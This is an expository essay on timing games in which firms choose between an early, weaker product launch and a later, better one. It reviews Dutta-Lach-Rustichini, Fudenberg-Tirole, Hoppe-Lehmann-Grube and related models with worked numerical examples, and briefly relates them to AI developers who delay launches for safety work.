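# Entering early with a weaker product or late with a better one: timing games with quality differences, and what they imply for careful AI developers

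## The choice between launching early and launching better

In a timing game, each player's main decision is when to act. Economists use these games to study product launches, particularly after a research breakthrough. Once the breakthrough is public, any capable firm can develop it into a product, which keeps improving until the firm stops work and starts selling. A firm that launches early has no rivals for a while, but its product is weaker than the one it could have sold by waiting. Waiting delays revenue, and quite possibly a competitor will already be in the market when the firm launches.

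Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, model this choice with two firms that each launch once, using a common technology whose quality rises at a steady rate. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, illustrate the choice with Apple and Samsung. The first handset on sale may win loyal customers and a network of related products, while the second may have more memory and features and cost less to make.

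AI developers face a version of the same choice. Careful developers, meaning those that delay launch for safety work, may lose the market to rushed developers that don't. But if the later, better product earns more, the extra earnings may make up for the delay, so it is important to know under what conditions that happens.

### How products of different quality compete

Products are vertically differentiated when they differ in quality and every buyer would choose the same one at equal prices. Red and blue cars differ in another way, because some buyers prefer red and others prefer blue. Even when buyers agree on which product is better, they disagree about how much the extra quality is worth, so both products can sell at different prices.

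In the standard model, each consumer has a taste for quality, m. A consumer who buys a product of quality q at price p gains mq − p, and buys nothing if that is negative. Tastes are spread evenly from 0 to b, each consumer buys at most one unit, and production costs nothing per unit. A monopolist charging p sells to everyone whose taste exceeds p/q, so it sells b − p/q units. Its best price is bq/2, at which half the consumers buy. Its revenue per unit of time is then b²q/4, so doubling the quality doubles the revenue.

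With two firms on the market, the consumer who is indifferent between them has taste (pH − pL)/(qH − qL), where H marks the better product and L the weaker one. Everyone above that point buys the better product. Below it, consumers buy the weaker product until the price is no longer worth paying. Each firm sets the price that earns it most given the other's price, and Lambertini and Tedeschi (2003), in *Sequential Entry in a Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, write out what follows:

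- revenue of the better product: 4b²qH²(qH − qL)/(4qH − qL)²
- revenue of the weaker product: b²qHqL(qH − qL)/(4qH − qL)²

Dividing the first by the second gives 4qH/qL, so the better product always earns more than four times as much as the weaker one. It sells exactly twice as many units at more than twice the price.

With b = 7, a thousand consumers in each unit of taste, and qualities of 1 and 2, the better product sells at a price of 4 to the 4,000 consumers with the strongest taste for quality. The weaker one sells at a price of 1 to the next 2,000, and the remaining 1,000 buy nothing. The better product earns 16,000 and the weaker one 2,000. If the weaker firm were alone, it would charge 3.5 and earn 12,250, so it loses about five sixths of its revenue when a product twice as good arrives.

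If the weaker firm tries to catch up by raising its quality to 1.9, its revenue falls to about 500 and the better firm's falls to about 2,100. The products are then so similar that buyers choose the lower price, and the firms keep undercutting each other. At exactly equal quality, the price drops to zero and both earn nothing. Against a rival at quality 2, the weaker firm does best at four sevenths of the rival's quality, about 1.14, where it earns only slightly more than 2,000. If the better product instead improves from 2 to 3 while the weaker one stays at 1, revenues rise to about 29,200 for the better firm and 2,400 for the weaker one. The weaker firm gains from its rival's improvement because the wider quality gap reduces price competition.

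Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, proved both of these effects in a closely related model, where consumers differ in income and, in equilibrium, all of them buy from one firm or the other. Their proof that the better product earns more starts by supposing that the better firm charges the same price as its rival. Every buyer would then prefer the better product, so the better firm would sell more than the rival did before and take in more revenue. Its own best price must earn at least as much. In the example, charging the rival's price of 1 would bring the better firm 6,500, against the rival's 2,000, and its best price brings 16,000.

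Lehmann-Grube (1997), in *Strategic Choice of Quality When Quality is Costly*, showed that the firm with the better product earns the higher profit even when quality is costly to develop. This holds for any convex fixed cost of quality (roughly, one where each further improvement costs at least as much as the last), whether the two firms choose their qualities simultaneously or in turn. Prusa and Aoki, in *Sequential vs. Simultaneous Choice With Endogenous Quality*, compared simultaneous and sequential choice using a cost function that Lambertini and Tedeschi identify as a special case of Lehmann-Grube's, so the better firm earns more there too. When the firms choose in turn, both invest less in quality than when they choose simultaneously, their combined profit rises, and consumers are worse off.

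The better product's advantage depends on an assumption about unit costs that is false in some industries. The price-matching argument works because the better product costs no more per unit to make, so its maker can always afford to match. Kuhn (2000), in *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, dropped that assumption and also let buyers get a basic benefit from the product whatever its quality. If quality raises the cost of each unit, and buyers care much more about the basic benefit than about quality, the weaker product earns more. Kuhn also objects that the standard model fits many markets poorly. Makers of the best cars, furniture and consumer electronics often do not sell the most units, whereas in the formulas above the better product outsells the weaker one two to one. That objection concerns market share, and a firm with a small share can still earn the most.

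### What a model without a calendar leaves out

In these models firms choose their qualities, then their prices, and the game ends. Even when one firm chooses its quality before the other, no time passes between the two choices, so the first firm sells nothing in the interval and the second loses nothing by choosing later. Under these assumptions, the firm that chooses first takes the high-quality position. Lambertini and Tedeschi describe it as an apparently well-established result in the literature that early entrants sell the better products, and they attribute this partly to the models leaving out time. High quality takes time to develop, and a firm gives up monopoly revenue while it is still developing its product.

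Dutta and colleagues make a related complaint. The static models have outcomes in which one firm sells a good product and the other a poor one, but they offer "no dynamic story for their emergence". Either of two identical firms could take either role, and the models don't determine which firm enters first or whether the first entrant sells the weaker or the better product.

Including launch dates changes the comparison. Suppose quality grows by one unit per period until launch and then stays fixed. One firm launches at date 1 with quality 1 and the other at date 2 with quality 2, facing the same consumers as before. The first entrant (the leader) earns 12,250 during its period alone and 2,000 per period after that. The second entrant (the follower) earns nothing until date 2 and 16,000 per period after that. From date 2 onwards, the follower gains on the leader by 14,000 per period, so it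 makes up the leader's 12,250 head start in seven eighths of a period.

Discounting favours the leader, whose good period comes first. At a discount rate ρ, a sum received t periods from now is worth e^(−ρt) of its face value today. With these launch dates, the follower still has the higher lifetime total if ρ is below about 0.76. At that rate, money loses more than half its value in a single period. Most firms are more patient than that, unless quality improves very slowly and a "period" lasts many years.

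But the firms could choose launch dates other than 1 and 2. The leader might prefer to wait longer, and the follower might prefer a wider gap. Economists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which each firm's plan is still its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. This rules out empty threats. If a firm announces that it will launch the moment its rival does, but launching then would lose it money, the rival can ignore the announcement.

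The method is to work backwards. Once the leader has launched at quality q1, the follower no longer has anyone to outguess, and simply picks the later date, and so the quality q2, that brings it the most. The leader can predict that reply. Both lifetime profits therefore depend on a single number, the date at which the leader enters, and the usual names for them are L for the leader's and F for the follower's. If the follower launches the better product, and leaving development costs aside for the moment, they are:

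- L = (e^(−ρq1) − e^(−ρq2)) × (monopoly revenue at q1)/ρ + e^(−ρq2) × (revenue of the weaker product)/ρ
- F = e^(−ρq2) × (revenue of the better product)/ρ

The first term of L is what the leader earns before a rival enters, and the second is what it earns afterwards. Most of the theory of launch timing compares L with F as the leader's launch date changes. Each firm would rather launch first when L exceeds F and second when F exceeds L.

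### The benchmark: a technology that never gets better

Economists first compared early and late adoption in a simpler case, in which waiting makes a technology cheaper to adopt but no better. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considered two identical firms that learn of a new cost-cutting process. A firm can take profit from its rival by adopting first, or wait and pay less to adopt. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of the field, restates the model with four profit flows.

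Suppose two firms each earn 4 million a year while neither has a new process, and 5 million once both have it. If only one has it, that firm earns 10 million and its rival earns 2 million. Adoption costs 100 million today, the cost falls at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Waiting a year therefore saves about 20 per cent of the current cost, half from interest and half from the falling price. Adopting first raises a firm's profit from 4 million to 10 million a year, so the first adopter should move in year 12, when the cost has fallen to 30 million and waiting another year would save only 6 million. The second adopter gains only 3 million a year, from 2 million to 5 million, so it should wait until year 19, when the cost has fallen to 15 million.

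In Reinganum's model each firm commits to its date at the outset, which makes these dates an equilibrium. The firms are identical but adopt at different times, and the first earns a larger lifetime profit, 41.5 million against 36.25 million. Reinganum (1981) extended the staggered pattern to larger industries in a companion article, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, and found that it persists even as the number of firms grows without limit.

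The commitment is hard to believe. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, dropped this assumption and let each firm watch the other and respond at once. If one firm plans to adopt in year 12, its rival does better by adopting slightly earlier and becoming the leader. The first firm then does better by adopting earlier still. The firms keep undercutting each other until being first is worth no more than being second. In the example, this happens a little after year 4, when adoption still costs 65 million. At any earlier date, a firm would rather let its rival go first.

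| Outcome | First adoption | Second adoption | First adopter's lifetime profit | Second adopter's lifetime profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms commit to dates in advance | year 12.0 | year 19.0 | 41.5 million | 36.25 million |
| Firms can respond at once | year 4.3 | year 19.0 | 29.25 million | 29.25 million |
| Neither firm ever adopts | – | – | 40 million | 40 million |

This is a preemption equilibrium, in which firms race to be first until leading and following are equally profitable. Economists call this rent equalization, where "rent" is the extra profit from having the new technology alone. A firm guaranteed the right to go first would wait until year 12 and earn 41.5 million, but rivalry forces adoption too early and destroys 12.25 million of that profit, a loss known as rent dissipation. In this example, the race leaves both firms worse off than if nobody had invented the process.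 Neither can stay out, because a firm that refuses to lead lets its rival choose a better date.

Fudenberg and Tirole noted two limits to this result. The equal payoffs hold for two firms but not, in general, for more. And if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together much later. If a sole adopter in the example earned 8 million a year instead of 10, a firm that adopted first at the best possible time would make a lifetime profit of 39.5 million, while each firm would make 40.25 million if both waited until year 30. Waiting together is therefore also an equilibrium, and it requires no enforcement or agreement.

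In this benchmark, neither firm can gain by launching something better, because the last adopter gets the same process as the first. Dutta and colleagues point out that if the cost of adoption also stays constant, the follower has no reason to wait, so it copies the leader immediately and preemption is the only possible outcome. If the technology improves with development time, the follower has a reason to wait even when costs don't fall. Waiting lets it launch a product that differs from the leader's, which softens price competition for both firms. The race may still happen, but the leader's payoff L can now be lower than the follower's payoff F even at the leader's own best date. In that case, one firm enters at its best date and the other waits and earns more, an outcome known as a maturation equilibrium. Whether a market reaches this outcome depends on how varied buyers' tastes are and,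 in later versions of the model, on what each further unit of development costs.

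## How early weak and late strong entry can be an equilibrium

In Dutta and colleagues' model, quality rises by one unit per unit of time, whether development happens in a public laboratory or inside the two firms. Each firm launches once, and its product keeps the quality it has on that date, though the model could also allow limited improvement after launch. Development takes time but costs no money. Dutta and colleagues asked whether two identical firms would launch at different dates with different qualities, or whether the race that Fudenberg and Tirole described would still decide the outcome.

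### The assumptions

A firm alone on the market earns more the better its product is. Once both firms are selling, each firm's revenue depends only on the gap between their qualities, so products of quality 1 and 2 bring in the same revenues as products of quality 11 and 12. The better firm earns more as the gap widens. Dutta and colleagues leave open whether the weaker firm gains or loses from a wider gap. They also assume that as a firm waits, its discounted revenue rises to a single peak and then falls.

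The rest of the argument depends heavily on the gap assumption, which the paper adopts because it makes the analysis much easier. The assumption fails in the standard model where consumers may buy neither product. In the earlier example, raising both qualities by 10 leaves the gap unchanged but increases the better product's revenue from 16,000 per period to about 20,600.

If both firms try to launch at the same instant, one of them, chosen at random, enters and the other has to decide again, as if a patent office had picked between two applicants. This rule excludes the outcome, possible in Fudenberg and Tirole's benchmark, in which both firms wait and adopt together. Excluding it matters little under price competition, because firms with equal products earn nothing.

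Games in continuous time can also produce odd results, because there is no "next moment" in which a firm can react. To check for this, Dutta and colleagues rebuilt the game with time divided into short steps. As the steps shrink, the outcomes approach those of the continuous version.

### The follower's lag and the two profit curves

Each extra year a follower waits widens the quality gap between its product and the leader's, which raises its future revenue but also delays it. Because revenue depends only on this gap, the best lag is the same whatever the leader's quality. If waiting ten years is best after a launch in year 3, it is also best after a launch in year 8.

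The follower's lifetime profit, valued on the day the leader launches, is therefore the same whenever that launch happens. Its value at date zero falls the longer the leader waits, because the leader's delay postpones the follower's launch by the same amount of time without benefiting the follower. So F falls from date zero onward.

The leader's revenue from the weaker product after the lag is again a fixed sum, measured from the day of launch, but its monopoly revenue during the lag grows with its quality. Delaying postpones all the leader's income but gives it a better product to sell while it has the market to itself. The improvement is worth more than the lost time at first and less later, so L rises to a single peak and then falls.

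With q for the leader's quality, which is also its launch date, the two curves are:

- F(q) = e^(−ρq) × C
- L(q) = e^(−ρq) × [A(q) + B]

A(q) is what the leader earns alone, which rises with q. B is what it earns once it has a rival, and C is the follower's fixed sum. Both payoffs contain the same discount factor, so the leader earns more than the follower when A(q) + B exceeds C. Because A(q) keeps rising, the payoff curves can cross only once. A firm would rather follow before the crossing and lead after it. If A(q) + B is larger than C from the start, the curves never cross and both firms try to launch immediately.

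### Whether the peak or the crossing comes first

Suppose the curves cross in year 7 and L peaks in year 9. A firm that knew its rival wouldn't launch first would launch in year 9. But leading pays more than following by then, so each firm tries to launch before the other, which moves the first launch up to year 7. Neither launches earlier, because until year 7 a firm gains by waiting, whether it ends up leading or following. Both try to launch in year 7, one succeeds, and the other follows after the usual lag. This is the benchmark's preemption equilibrium, except that the second product is now better than the first.

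Now swap the dates, so that L peaks in year 7 and the curves cross in year 9. One firm plans to launch in year 7 or, if it has somehow failed to, as soon as possible afterwards. The other plans to hold back until year 9. Neither can do better by changing its plan:

- The second firm could launch before year 7, but it would earn less than the peak value of L, and following in year 7 pays more than that peak.
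- The first firm could wait beyond year 7, but its rival won't launch before year 9, so a delay only moves it down the falling side of L. Holding out until year 9 is no better. Both roles pay the same by then, and they pay less than the first firm could have earned by leading in year 7.

This is the maturation equilibrium, and rivalry destroys none of the leader's profit from going first.

The leader would like to swap places with the follower, which earns more, but can't. A firm can make sure it leads by launching sooner, but it can follow only if its rival launches first. Competition therefore removes any extra profit from moving first but not the extra profit from moving second.

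If the leader refuses to launch and waits for the other firm to launch first, one of the two will still launch. From year 9 on, leading pays more than following, so both firms will try to launch then, whatever they have said before. Just before year 9, a firm that expects its rival to hold back would rather launch than wait, because L is falling. The remaining possibility is that the firms take turns as the designated leader.

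Dutta and colleagues also rule out a change of designated leader over time. Suppose one firm is due to launch in year 7 and the other in year 8, in each case only if nobody has launched yet. Shortly before year 8, the first firm would hold back in order to follow. Knowing this, the second firm would launch right away, since it would only lose money by waiting until year 8. This earlier launch makes the first firm hold back earlier still, and after a finite number of such steps the second firm's launch date reaches year 7. The first firm then wouldn't launch in year 7 either, which contradicts the plan.

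The proof doesn't show which firm enters early and which waits. There are two equilibria, one for each assignment of roles, and each firm prefers the one in which it waits. Dutta and colleagues later use differences between incumbents and newcomers to choose between them. The proof also applies only to pure strategies, in which no firm chooses its entry date at random.

Smirnov and Wait give a compact version of the test, which uses the lower of L and F at each date. If F starts at least as high as L and never rises, the leader enters when this lower curve first reaches its highest point. That is where the curves cross if they cross before L peaks, or L's peak if L peaks first.

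Without the condition on F, the lower-curve rule can fail. In one of their examples, two people each own an asset whose price keeps rising, and the second to sell gets less because the first has already sold. Both curves rise over time and cross three times. Each crossing is a possible equilibrium, and both sellers do best at the last one. The rule would pick the final date of the game, which is not an equilibrium because by then each seller would gain by selling first. In *General timing games with multiple players*, Matros, Smirnov and Wait (2026) extend the theory to any number of unequal firms but still require that followers' profits never rise as the leader delays. For two firms, they also find another type of preemption and cases with no equilibrium in pure strategies.

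### An example with varied tastes

To see what makes L peak first, Dutta and colleagues adapt an example from Shaked and Sutton. Consumers' tastes for quality run evenly from a to b, where b is more than twice a. Holding b fixed and lowering a makes consumers more varied. A firm alone on the market earns b²q/4 per unit of time, as in the standard model. Once there are two firms, every consumer buys from one or the other, and the equilibrium prices are proportional to the quality gap g:

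- the better product sells at (2b − a)g/3 and earns (2b − a)²g/9
- the weaker product sells at (b − 2a)g/3 and earns (b − 2a)²g/9

Consumers with tastes above (a + b)/3 buy the better product, and the rest buy the weaker one.

The follower chooses g to make g × e^(−ρg) as large as possible. Widening the gap slightly raises revenue by a proportion 1/g and loses a proportion ρ to discounting, so the best gap is 1/ρ. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the follower launches ten years after the leader, and at 20 per cent, five years after. Putting this lag into the two curves gives:

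- L(q) = e^(−ρq) × [(1 − 1/e)b²q/(4ρ) + (b − 2a)²/(9eρ²)]
- F(q) = e^(−ρq) × (2b − a)²/(9eρ²)

Here e is about 2.718, and 1/e is how much a sum loses its value to over a lag of 1/ρ: one unit shrinks to about 0.37. Algebra then gives the two dates that matter:

- the curves cross at q = (4/3)(1 − a²/b²)/(ρ(e − 1))
- L peaks at q = (1/ρ)[1 − (4/9)(1 − 2a/b)²/(e − 1)]

As consumers become more varied, the crossing moves later and the peak moves earlier. The peak moves earlier because more varied consumers raise revenue once both firms are selling, and a leader that delays its launch also delays that revenue.

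There is a quick way to find the point where the outcome switches. At the peak of L, a short delay gains exactly as much as it loses, and this makes the bracket in L equal to (1 − 1/e)b²/(4ρ²). The follower earns more than the leader if its own fixed sum exceeds that, which simplifies to

a/b < 2 − (3/2)√(e − 1) ≈ 0.034.

Dutta and colleagues describe the threshold as a positive constant that doesn't depend on anything else in the model, and working through the arithmetic gives the same result. The condition is demanding, because the consumer who cares most about quality has to value it about thirty times as much as the one who cares least.

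The discount rate does not affect the comparison between leader and follower. If launch dates were fixed, patience would favour the follower, but here the firms choose their dates, and impatient firms launch sooner. Doubling the discount rate halves the time to each launch. For the same reason, the speed at which the technology improves does not affect the comparison either.

The following figures, also calculated from these formulas, are for tastes up to 7, a thousand consumers per unit of taste and a discount rate of 10 per cent. The second launch always comes ten years after the first.

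| Lowest taste (a) | L peaks | Curves cross | First launch | Leader's lifetime profit | Follower's lifetime profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 7.41 | year 7.76 | year 7.41 (maturation) | 369,000 | 382,000 |
| 0.2 | year 7.70 | year 7.75 | year 7.70 (maturation) | 359,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 | year 8.68 | year 7.60 | year 7.60 (preemption) | 323,000 | 323,000 |
| 2 | year 9.52 | year 7.13 | year 7.13 (preemption) | 289,000 | 289,000 |

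When a = 0, the follower's product has a quality of 17.4 and the leader's 7.4, and the follower earns about 3.5 per cent more. This is the largest advantage the example allows, because a can't fall below zero. At a = 0.2, the follower earns only half a per cent more.

The leader also does fairly well in the first row, earning about four fifths of the 451,000 that a monopolist would earn by waiting until year 10 if it never faced a rival.

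These races also reduce the leader's profit only slightly. In the last row, a firm with a guaranteed right to lead would wait until year 9.5 and earn 299,000, and the race lowers that by about 3 per cent. In the benchmark with falling adoption costs, the race lowered the leader's profit by nearly 30 per cent. The follower earns much more with the race than without it. If the leader waited until year 9.5, the follower would earn only 227,000, because it would not launch until year 19.5. An earlier first launch also brings the second one forward, and the two firms together earn more than they would without the race.

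### Whether the consumers would buy

In the example, consumers can refuse to buy from a monopolist but have to buy once there are two firms. While the leader is alone, it charges a price that everyone with a taste below b/2 refuses. All of those people start buying when the follower arrives. Economists often assume that everyone buys (a "covered market") because this simplifies the prices, but here that assumption fails in exactly the cases that produce maturation.

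In the first row of the table, the weaker product has quality 7.4 and sells at a price of 23.3 after the second launch. Its customers are supposed to be everyone with a taste below 2.33. The keenest of them values the product at 2.33 × 7.4, or about 17.3, which is 6 less than the price, so nobody in the group would buy. A consumer would need a taste of at least 3.15 to find the weaker product worth its price, and consumers that keen prefer the better product. The better product's share of the market is supposed to start at a taste of 2.33, but consumers with tastes below 2.68 would not buy it either, because they value it at less than its price of 46.7.

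In the second row, the weaker product's equilibrium price is 22, but no customer values it at more than 18.5, so nobody would buy it. The same is true at every value of a/b low enough for maturation.

The trouble arises because the quality gap is large compared with the leader's quality. The follower waits long enough to open a gap of 10 over a product whose quality is only 7.4. The weaker firm's price rises with the gap, but what consumers would pay for its product depends on that product's quality. If both products were very good and nearly equal, almost everyone would buy voluntarily, and with a at zero the revenues in the standard model would approach those in the example.

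Wauthy (1996), in *Quality Choice in Models of Vertical Differentiation*, worked out when everyone buys. For two products of quality q1 and q2, with q2 the better, the outcome depends on b/a:

- up to (2q2 + q1)/(q2 − q1), everyone buys at the ordinary equilibrium prices
- from there up to (4q2 − q1)/(q2 − q1), everyone buys only because the weaker firm keeps its price at the most that the least keen consumer will pay
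- beyond that, some consumers buy nothing

If b/a is below 2, the better firm takes the whole market. With the qualities in the first row of the table, the two limits are about 4.2 and 6.2, and maturation requires a ratio of about 30. Only the last row, where the ratio is 3.5, passes the test. In that row, the weaker product costs 10 and the least keen consumer values it at 14, so everyone buys and the outcome is a race.

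Wauthy also let firms choose their qualities, simultaneously and at no cost, up to some maximum. Some consumers then buy nothing whenever b/a exceeds about 8.7. He concludes that a model should let the firms' choices determine whether everyone buys, because that is one of the main things they compete over. *A Note on Market Coverage in Vertical Differentiation Models with Fixed Costs* (Liao, 2008) adds a fixed cost of improving quality. With that cost, a market in which everyone buys at the ordinary prices is never an equilibrium, and if tastes are varied enough, some consumers buy nothing in the only equilibrium.

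Correcting the mistake reverses the result at the dates in the first row. If consumers can choose not to buy, the follower's better product earns about 153,000 a year instead of 218,000, and the leader's weaker one about 16,000 instead of 54,000. With launches still at years 7.4 and 17.4, the leader's lifetime profit is then 302,000 and the follower's 269,000. The leader loses a larger share of its revenue from the years when both products are on sale, but most of its profit comes from its ten years alone in the market, which are unaffected. Firms facing these revenues would choose different dates, so this calculation doesn't establish the new equilibrium, but it removes the reason for thinking that the follower earns more.

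The example still fails if the product has some basic use, whatever its quality, that even people with no taste for quality would pay for. For everyone to buy in the first row, that use would have to be worth at least 23.3 to each consumer. But a leader could also charge for it from the first day, before the technology had improved at all. By selling to all 7,000 consumers at 23.3, then competing with the follower from year 10, the leader would earn 1,233,000 over its lifetime, against the follower's 801,000, so both firms would try to launch immediately.

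### What is left of the result

The argument about the peak and the crossing doesn't depend on the example, or even on the gap assumption. Dutta and colleagues point out that they used only two properties of the curves, that F falls and that L has a single peak. If revenues depend on how good both products are, the follower's best lag changes with the leader's quality and is harder to calculate, but the curves can still have those properties.

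If they don't, there may be several equilibria, but Dutta and colleagues say that each will still be either a preemption or a maturation equilibrium. They refer to the general theory in *A Theory of Stopping Time Games with Applications to Product Innovations* (Dutta and Rustichini, 1993), which reduces the problem to one firm choosing the best date to stop. The leader faces this problem when its rival is willing to wait.

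The example was supposed to give a reason to expect L to peak before the curves cross. Without such a reason, maturation is a logical possibility that may never occur. The example doesn't supply one, because its calculation relies on customers who would not buy. Varied tastes do soften price competition, which raises the value of arriving later with a better product. Dutta and colleagues also suggest that races result when the first entrant can lock in its customers or when imitation is slow, but they don't work out either case. An earlier version of their paper has a second example, in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. Its revenues satisfy the same assumptions, but these are as consistent with a race as with maturation.

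A better-supported reason is the cost of development, which this model sets to zero. *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition* (Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube, 2001) extends the model to include this cost and lets consumers refuse to buy. It finds a race when development is cheap and a second-mover advantage when development is expensive.

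## How development costs decide between a race and a waiting game

Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube found that the follower has an advantage when development is expensive, and this advantage grows as costs rise. The firms are then in a waiting game, in which each would rather follow than lead.

Higher development costs can favor the follower. Each firm pays for development until it launches, so the follower pays for longer, and for any given launch date of the leader, higher costs hurt it more. But higher costs also make the leader want to launch much sooner, with a much weaker product, and this can outweigh the follower's extra cost. The example below shows how. It is not from the article, and it uses the simplest possible cost, a constant amount per unit of time.

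### An example with costs and voluntary purchase

Consumers' tastes run from 0 to 1, and nobody has to buy. The discount rate is 1, so one unit of time corresponds to ten years at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Both firms start developing at date 0, quality rises by one unit per unit of time, and each firm pays c per unit of time until it launches. If the follower launches the better product, lifetime profits are:

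- L = (e^(−q1) − e^(−q2)) × q1/4 + e^(−q2) × (revenue of the weaker product) − c(1 − e^(−q1))
- F = e^(−q2) × (revenue of the better product) − c(1 − e^(−q2))

The revenues come from the standard formulas for two competing products, with b = 1.

Once the leader has launched, the follower keeps developing as long as this adds more to its profit than it costs. By waiting a moment longer, it loses a moment's revenue and pays a moment's development cost, but its revenue is higher forever after. It should launch when the gain equals the two losses. If x is the leader's quality divided by the follower's, that happens when

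q2 = [4(4 − 3x + 2x²)/(4 − x)³ − c] × (4 − x)²/(4(1 − x)).

Each value of x gives a q2, and multiplying the two gives q1. Running x through its range therefore traces out both profit curves. The results for six levels of cost are:

| Cost (c) | L peaks | Curves cross | First launch | Second launch | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.71 (race) | 1.57 | 0.0568 | 0.0568 |
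| 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 (race) | 1.34 | 0.0317 | 0.0317 |
| 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 (waiting) | 1.21 | 0.0205 | 0.0212 |
| 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 (waiting) | 0.98 | 0.0110 | 0.0194 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.21 (waiting) | 0.75 | 0.0041 | 0.0211 |
| 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.07 (waiting) | 0.56 | 0.0006 | 0.0235 |

Dutta and colleagues' example assumed that everyone buys once there are two firms, which left open what happens if consumers can refuse. The first row shows that the firms race in that case if development is free. For tastes up to 7, a thousand consumers per unit of taste and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the first launch comes in year 7.1 and the second in year 15.7. Each firm earns about 278,000, so varied tastes alone don't produce a second-mover advantage here.

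The race becomes a waiting game at a development cost of about 0.058. Just above that cost, the follower earns only slightly more than the leader, but the gap grows quickly as the cost rises. At 0.08 the follower earns about 77 per cent more than the leader, and at 0.10 about five times as much.

When c = 0.08, the leader launches at date 0.38, and the follower launches at date 0.98 with a product 2.6 times as good. The leader spends 0.025 on development and earns 0.029 while it is alone in the market and 0.007 afterwards. The follower spends twice as much on development, 0.050, but earns 0.069, so its profit is about 0.019, compared with about 0.011 for the leader.

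### Why higher costs favour the follower

Suppose first that the leader's launch date is fixed at 0.5. Raising c from 0 to 0.08 lowers the leader's profit from 0.050 to 0.010 and the follower's from 0.067 to 0.010. The follower loses more, which eliminates its advantage over the leader. This is why the crossing in the table moves earlier as costs rise, since a firm then has to launch sooner for its rival to prefer following.

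But the leader also changes its launch date. A higher development cost gives both firms a direct reason to launch earlier, because launching ends their spending on development. If the leader launches at 0.5, the follower arrives 0.87 units of time later when development is free and only 0.61 later when c is 0.08. This shorter gap gives the leader less time to sell a better product without competition, which reduces its reward for developing one.

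The direct saving has the larger effect. If only the leader paid the 0.08 and the follower replied as though development were free, the peak of L would move from 0.96 to about 0.47. The follower's faster reply brings it forward further, to 0.38. The crossing moves less, from 0.71 to 0.50, so the peak now comes before the crossing instead of after it. The leader therefore launches at its own best date, and nobody has a reason to preempt it.

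The follower benefits as the leader's product gets weaker. In the last three rows of the table, the follower's profit rises from 0.0194 to 0.0235 as the cost of development increases, even though it pays more for each unit of time. At c = 0.12, the leader launches almost immediately with a product one eighth as good as the follower's, so the follower sells almost as if it had no rival.

If the development cost is above about 0.133, leading is unprofitable at any date when a follower will enter. A firm alone in the market would still make money up to a cost of 0.25, so between these two levels there is room for only one firm. Each firm would then wait for the other to give up, which is a different game from the one in the table.

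### How high a high cost is

In the version with tastes up to 7 and a thousand consumers per unit of taste, a cost of 0.058 corresponds to about 28,000 a year. If development were free, a firm without rivals would launch in year 10 and take in 122,500 a year. The switch between a race and a waiting game therefore comes when a year of development costs nearly a quarter of that annual revenue.

At the switch between a race and a waiting game, development costs equal about 53 per cent of the leader's lifetime revenue and about 65 per cent of the follower's, with costs and revenue both discounted to date 0. These shares are very high, so if this example is typical, a firm for which development is a moderate expense should expect a race.

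What matters for the outcome is the cost relative to the market, and for a market with one consumer per unit of taste a single number captures it:

κ = ρc/b²

When ρ and b both equal 1, κ equals c, so the switch in who earns more comes at a κ of about 0.058 for any discount rate and any b. Doubling the discount rate therefore has the same effect on who earns more as doubling the cost. In Dutta and colleagues' example, where development was free, the discount rate had no effect on who earned more.

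The same scaling applies to market size and the speed of quality improvement. If there are twice as many consumers at every level of taste, or if quality improves twice as fast, development can cost each firm twice as much before the outcome changes. All else equal, firms should race when a product improves quickly and serves a huge market, and wait when it improves slowly, costs a lot to develop and serves a small market. If development spending rises along with a proportional increase in market size or the speed of progress, κ stays the same.

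The example leaves out a great deal. The threshold would move if costs rose as quality improved, or if the market grew while the firms were developing. I would still expect the direction to hold, because it depends on the leader's wish to stop paying sooner.

### A method for curves with several peaks

Each of the leader's profit curves in this example has one peak, which makes the peak and the crossing easy to compare. In other problems, L can rise, fall and rise again. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube showed how to handle such cases in *Innovation timing games* (2005). Their method amounts to Smirnov and Wait's lower-curve rule, under which the leader enters when the smaller of L and F first reaches its highest value.

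Suppose L climbs to 10 in year 3, sinks for a while, and then climbs to 12 in year 9. F starts at 15 and falls steadily. What happens depends on how far F has fallen by the time L recovers:

- If the curves meet in year 8 at a value of 11, the smaller of the two is highest there. The firms wait through the first peak and race in year 8, and each earns 11.
- If F falls faster and the curves meet at a value of 9, the smaller of the two is highest in year 3. One firm launches then and earns 10, and its rival follows and earns more.

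In the second case the leader does not wait for the later peak of 12, because its rival would preempt it at the crossing, where leading is worth only 9.

In the example with costs, F starts at least as high as L and never rises, as the rule requires. F falls throughout because a leader that waits longer brings a better product to market, which forces the follower to charge less. These two conditions also make the equilibrium entry date unique. Since F never rises and the highest value L has reached so far never falls, the two can meet at only one level.

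A second-mover advantage doesn't guarantee that firms wait. Smirnov and Wait (2021), in *Preemption with a second-mover advantage*, allow the two firms to have different payoffs and the leader's and follower's payoff curves to have several peaks. They find that a preemption equilibrium can exist even when both firms would rather follow than lead at every date.

### Better products and cheaper production

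Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube applied their method to two kinds of innovation. In product innovation, waiting improves the product, and they again found a waiting game only when development costs are high. In process innovation, waiting makes the same product cheaper to produce, and they found a waiting game at any level of development cost. In both cases, the follower's advantage grows as development costs rise.

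A cheaper process would favour the follower more than a better product does, plausibly because a follower with lower production costs can undercut a leader selling an identical product and take all its customers. The leader keeps some customers if the two products differ in quality.

This also hurts the follower, because it can't charge more than its rival's production cost without losing the market again. Which effect is larger depends on demand, and two simple cases in which development is free give different results.

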